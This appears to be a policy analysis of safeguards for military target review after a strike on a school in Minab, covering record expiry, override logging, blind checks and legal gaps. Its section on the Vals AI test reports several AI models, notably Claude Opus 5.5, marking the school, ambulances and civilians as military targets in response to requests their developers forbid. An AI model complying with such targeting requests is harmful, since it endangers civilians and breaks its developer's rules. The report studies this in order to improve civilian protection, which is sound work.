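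The Democrats won both chambers in the elections but do not take control until January. On 10 November, the outgoing House voted 211 to 204 to send Massie's impeachment resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it (CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). One complaint in the resolution was that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian protection work before the strike (The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026)).

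On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru reported that the Pentagon had still not given the cause of the strike and that Trump was considering new attacks on Iran.

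## Ways to protect review when targeting speeds up

Before the Minab strike, software reportedly warned commanders that their intelligence was old, and they approved the target anyway. One remedy is to have the system block any target record past a certain age from the strike list until someone adds new evidence.

### Old records and ignored warnings

A strict expiry date would catch stale records, including the one for the Minab school, but it would miss a record that was wrong from the start, like the one for the Belgrade target, which was only weeks old.

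The number of analysts a command needs to keep its target records current depends on when they do the work. Suppose a command keeps records on 4,000 fixed sites and requires new evidence on each every two years. It then has to renew 2,000 records a year. At half an hour each, that takes 1,000 hours, which is less than a year's work for one analyst. If the command instead lets all the records lapse and has two weeks to renew them before a war, the work takes 2,000 hours and requires about 14 analysts working ten hours a day without a day off. Both estimates are probably too low because they leave out the time needed to obtain new pictures. Updating several thousand North Korean targets took more than a year.

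An age limit on target records fails if every review resets the record's date. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, so its record would have looked current in February 2026 if each review had reset the date. The date should therefore be that of the newest evidence of how people use the building, regardless of when someone last opened or edited the record. A commander could also defeat the rule by setting too long a limit, such as 15 years.

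Some exceptions are necessary, for example when a missile crew is about to fire. An officer who overrides an alert could be required to give their name and a written reason specific to that target, and both would stay on the record for everyone who handled it later. At two minutes each, 500 overrides would take nearly 17 hours of senior officers' time. The requirement is partly meant to slow overrides enough that officers drop some targets instead.

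A written reason would also show a later inquiry what the officer knew. This gives officers an incentive to check the target, but also to have a subordinate sign. The most likely failure is that officers would write a stock phrase. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already reject "operational necessity" as a sufficient reason for 48-hour vetting, and the same rule could apply here. A better form would ask what the officer believes the building is used for today, and how he knows. The form would be useless if he could apply one answer to 300 targets with a single click.

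Linking databases can help when correct information exists but doesn't reach the decision-maker. If the imagery tools had fed into MIDB, the analyst's 2019 remark could have appeared beside the Minab record. The Pentagon's revised targeting manual states that the targeting enterprise should "not rely on local databases", according to the Los Angeles Times. Reading the extra remarks might take a reviewer a minute or two per target, but building the links can take years, as the delays to MARS show.

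A link does not guarantee that anyone reads the remark. After ten years of observation, the warehouse in the port town might have 200 remarks attached to it, nearly all about lorries. It would be safer if a remark that contradicted the record automatically put the target on hold until someone with permission to edit the record had answered it. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade location had no power to place a hold. Holds would need a deadline for an answer, because without one a few cautious analysts could freeze much of the list. Linked systems also need to show where each piece of information came from, or two analysts who repeat the same remark may seem to confirm each other.

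### Who reviews, and for how long

A second reviewer helps most if she uses a different source and does not know what the first reviewer concluded. In a blind check, she would get only the coordinates and a recent commercial image, and would write down what she thinks the building is before seeing the target record. In the experiment with alien patients, people followed bad advice less often when they had to give their own answer before seeing it.

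A blind check probably catches a wider range of errors than the other measures. It can reveal a stale record or a mistaken identity, and sometimes a wrong location, because the building at the coordinates may look nothing like the one in the folder. It cannot reveal people who are out of sight, such as a family in the basement. Checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, so a command might reserve the check for places where people could plausibly live, study or receive medical care, plus a random sample of the rest.

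A rushed second reviewer may simply ask a colleague what the building is, or write something too vague to be wrong, such as "large building in a walled compound", which fits both a barracks and a school. The form should include a specific question about signs of civilian use. Red teams do similar work for a whole strike cell and, like the second reviewer, need to be independent.

Minimum review times are easier to impose. The approval button could stay locked for five minutes per target. Reviewing 1,000 targets would then take 83 hours, or about one working day for ten people. This would help reviewers catch errors that are visible in the folder but take more than a glance to notice, such as an old date on an image. It would achieve almost nothing if the folder contained only the faulty record. Reviewers could also open ten folders at once and wait for the buttons to unlock. The minimum can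 also become the norm, so that a colleague who spends 20 minutes on a doubtful building looks slow. Requiring reviewers to open the newest image and enter its date is probably better than requiring a minimum time, although people can also click through steps without paying attention.

A daily cap on each reviewer's approvals limits fatigue, but a faster pace of targeting then requires more reviewers. *Testing the Limits*, a legal analysis by Shoker, a former OpenAI policy lead, and Dorsey, a law professor, reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 342 a day. If each reviewer could approve at most 30 targets a day, at 15 minutes each, 12 reviewers could have kept up with the average pace, but the 1,000 targets of the first day would have required 34.

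Those numbers are small for a campaign of that size, although 15 minutes is enough only if new pictures and other sources are already at hand. A command could get around the cap by letting untrained staff approve targets, or by counting a compound with 12 buildings as one target. Counting a compound this way is especially risky if one of the buildings has become a school. The cap should therefore count each building separately.

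### Which targets can wait

The military objection to these measures is that delay leads to deaths and lets targets escape. Klare reports that Admiral Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, said AI tools help leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". The objection is serious, because a missile crew may fire at a city during a ten-minute review.

The risk of losing a target during a delay depends on how long it stays in place. Suppose that, on average, a mobile launcher stays for 45 minutes after a drone finds it, a commander stays in a house for six hours, and an army unit stays in a building for ten years. If a target's chance of leaving is the same at every moment, the share of such targets that will have left after a delay of t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average stay.

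| Delay for review | Launchers gone | Commanders gone | Army units gone from their buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 3% | Almost none |
| 1 hour | 74% | 15% | Almost none |
| 1 day | Almost all | 98% | 0.03% |

The average stays are invented, but they differ so much that the pattern would hold even if the figures changed considerably. The objection is strong for launchers, fairly strong for commanders, and very weak for buildings. The same formula gives a 39% chance that the army has left a building no one has checked for five years, so for fixed sites, failing to review is by far the larger risk.

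Some buildings are urgent targets at the start of a war. An air-defence headquarters can direct fire at the first aircraft to arrive, and soldiers may empty an ammunition store once the bombing begins. But planners usually know about these sites in advance, and they can postpone strikes on any they have not checked. The remaining drawback is that checking a warehouse takes time analysts could spend looking for launchers.

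This supports setting different review periods for different targets: minutes when someone is about to attack, longer for a moving target that doesn't yet threaten anyone, and days for a building. Tactical patience applies the same reasoning to people under observation. Varying review periods in this way would mainly catch outdated records, and would probably not have prevented the Kabul strike.

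Staff would be tempted to call everything urgent, because the urgent route is easier. A rule based on whether the target can move, and whether anyone is in immediate danger, leaves less room for this than one based on how important the target is. The rule could also require the officer to write down what would happen if the attack waited an hour. If 80% of a command's buildings went through the urgent route, its superiors would know something was wrong.

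### Testing whether reviewers are paying attention

Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A command could similarly plant false targets in its review queue, such as a clinic that an old record lists as a military building.

Suppose a command plants 20 deliberately wrong targets in a list of 1,000 that already contains 10 errors. This gives reviewers 2% more work. If they catch 12 of the 20, the command can estimate that they catch about 60% of errors of that kind, though with so few planted targets the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The planted targets also triple the number of errors in the queue, which may help counter people's tendency to miss things they rarely encounter.

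Someone might attack a planted target, so staff would have to run the test on a copy of the list or make it technically impossible for a planted record to reach an aircraft or missile. The test loses its value if reviewers can recognise the fakes or warn each other about them. It also measures only the kinds of error its designers thought of. A commander under pressure may suspend it when a war begins, which is when its results would matter most.

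Software can log review times and rejected targets automatically, which adds almost no time to the review. The logs don't catch errors by themselves, but a supervisor could use them to see within hours that someone had approved 200 targets at 20 seconds each. The log should also record which images and reports the reviewer opened, because a folder left open on a screen looks like a long review. An inspector outside the command should hold a copy, so that access to the record doesn't depend on the command. The Dutch military, for example, claimed for years that the video from the day after the Hawija strike no longer existed.

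### Software that checks target records

A program could look up the coordinates of every target on public maps and in business listings, compare old satellite images with new ones, and flag contradictions for a person to examine. Because this takes little human time per site, a command could check its whole database every month instead of waiting for a war. This would catch some outdated records and some protected places missing from the no-strike list. Reuters found the Minab school in Iranian business listings, so even a simple search might have flagged it.

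People would still have to check each flag. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records are wrong, and the program catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It would produce 650 flags, of which 160 would be real errors and 490 would be false alarms. At 20 minutes per flag, five analysts would need a little over a week to check them all. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding 160 wrong records in peacetime, but the analysts could not finish the work on the night before an attack.

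The program would also miss 40 errors, and staff might treat those records as safe because the program had not flagged them. Some Central Command staff reportedly made this mistake with Maven. The screen should at least distinguish "no conflict found" from "no public information found". Public sources can also be manipulated. For example, an army could add a fake school to an online map to protect a depot. A flag should therefore start an investigation rather than automatically remove the target.

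Other software could check for civilians just before an attack. The Belfer Center describes systems that detect passing civilians and the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack if they find either. This could help protect civilians nobody knew were there, but only if a working sensor is watching the place.

In June 2026, Bloomberg described an automated comparison with sites such as Google Maps and reported that the Pentagon had just introduced an effort "along these lines". This was apparently Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). The announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, mainly promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". It also promises testing, oversight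 and better accuracy, and states that the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves, but it does not mention old target records or public maps.

Agent Network may still include such a check. But if it mainly produces more options in less time, it will add to the reviewers' work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) also raises doubts about the system's reliability. Vishal Sikka, former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. His argument probably applies less to a narrow question about one building than to a continuous search of everything the military knows. An unnamed defence intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network,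 said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

The Civilian Protection Center has worked on software to protect civilians, including a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the time savings the Pentagon claims for the Center's AI assistant. They also ask why the military was not already using these tools if they protect civilians.

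### What the Vals test found

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published on 17 November 2026, gives some evidence of how current AI models interpret a site like Minab. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, tested 14 models from eight developers. Two of the three exercises used artificial battlefield scenes, and the third used real satellite pictures of Minab from 2024 and 2025.

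IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the pictures showed the wall between the school and the military compound. The researchers asked each model to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, sometimes with a limit of three targets. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline. Each model had 32 trials with a plain request.

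Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, marked the school in 22 of the 32 trials, or 69%. That was double the rate of any model from another company, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. The three OpenAI models never marked it. But EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that when the researchers worded the request differently, GPT-6 Astra marked the school in 28% of trials, GPT-6 Luna in 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 41%. Opus 5.5's rate barely changed, at 72%. The OpenAI models' perfect score on the plain request is therefore weak evidence that they could recognise the school.

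The scores reflect both how readily a model picks targets and how well it tells a school from a barracks. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in only 6% of its responses to satellite pictures, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. A model that marks so few targets will rarely mark a school, even if it can't tell one from a barracks. If the 69% rate at which Opus 5.5 marked the school comes from the same trials as the 92%, it marked the school in about three quarters of the responses in which it marked anything. The researchers link the increase in marking to a January 2026 revision of the constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%.

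In one exercise with artificial drone pictures, Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses to plain requests. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did so in 73%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest rate at 79%. These rates include correct marks on soldiers and vehicles, but Opus 5.5 also drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene.

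Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said the requests were "very clearly" against its rules. A spokesperson said the company bans users who make such requests and had begun work on further safeguards before the report came out. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, which carries Bloomberg's account, the spokesperson also said the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. Anthropic maintains that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

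The test has clear limits. Vals used models sold to the public, while the Pentagon has access to some special government versions. The test left out legal checks and human review, and the models did not decide whether to strike. All the satellite trials concerned one school, so they do not show how often a model would mistake other schools for military sites. The published accounts give no score for human analysts on the same pictures. The test also does not show that Claude or any other tested model played a part in the real strike.

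Vals asked the models to find targets, which is the main limit on applying its result to a checker. A checker would answer a different question, such as whether the use of a building had changed since 2013, and could consult maps and listings as well as pictures. The same model might do much better at that. But the result is a good reason not to trust an AI model to notice a school from a satellite picture alone, even when the wall around it is visible.

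Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting, whether in decision support or in autonomous weapons. Her objection is strongest where a model proposes or approves targets. A model that flags outdated records can still be useful even if it misses half of them, as long as it only adds warnings and every other check stays in place. It becomes dangerous when a command uses it to justify removing those checks.

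### What the rules require

American rules on human judgement mainly concern weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

Maven falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, as Sari (2026) summarises them, because a person approves each strike. Peter Asaro, a scholar who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that systems such as Lavender have essentially automated targeting, even if they do not meet the strict definition. The directive also does not define "appropriate" in terms of minutes or evidence.

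No US statute appears to set a minimum review time for targets that software proposes, or a maximum age for the intelligence behind them. Congress does require the Pentagon to report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and on changes to its directive on such weapons. Among the rules on civilian harm, Instruction 3000.17 comes closest to an evidence standard because it provides for positive identification criteria, but each command chooses its own criteria. The provisions on Minab in this year's defence bills concern the release of the investigation report.

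State laws on AI safety are aimed at dangers other than those of military targeting. Illinois's SB315 requires companies to evaluate their models for "catastrophic risks", but Shoker and Dorsey write that such frameworks have historically left out military decision support and focused on cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Brennan Center considers the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warns that they may weaken further under President Trump.

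International talks have a similar gap. Common Dreams reports that governments met in Geneva in March 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons and scheduled a second round for 31 August. Decision support fits better under a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024, which covers military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. But that resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report (Acheson, 2025).

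The US-led Political Declaration of 2023, which covers military AI more broadly, calls on states to use methods, data sources and documentation that their own defence staff can audit, according to Perry World House (2026). This supports keeping logs, but the declaration is not binding. In September 2025, an expert commission advising REAIM, a series of international conferences on responsible military AI, recommended that human responsibility cover a system's whole life, from design to use. The law lecturer Mark Tsagas argues that such principles rarely become operating rules because states fear that restrictions would help less scrupulous enemies, as summarised in Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*.

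The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding limits on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those designed to attack people. It has also argued that decision-support software should assist human judgement without replacing it, and that people need enough time to exercise that judgement. It does not appear to have proposed a minimum number of minutes for review or a maximum age for intelligence.

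Without waiting for Congress or a treaty, the Pentagon could add a rule to Instruction 3000.17 that forbids attacks on a fixed site without recent evidence of the site's current use, except in response to an immediate threat. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the date of the evidence with the date of the attack. This rule would be easier to write than a single legal minimum for review time, since five minutes is too long for soldiers under fire and too short for a suspected clinic.

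The existing duty to take feasible precautions may already be moving in this direction. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the standard an attacker has to meet by making additional precautions feasible. If a program can compare thousands of records with new pictures in a day, a commander will struggle to argue that there was no time to check a building that had stood in the same place for ten years.
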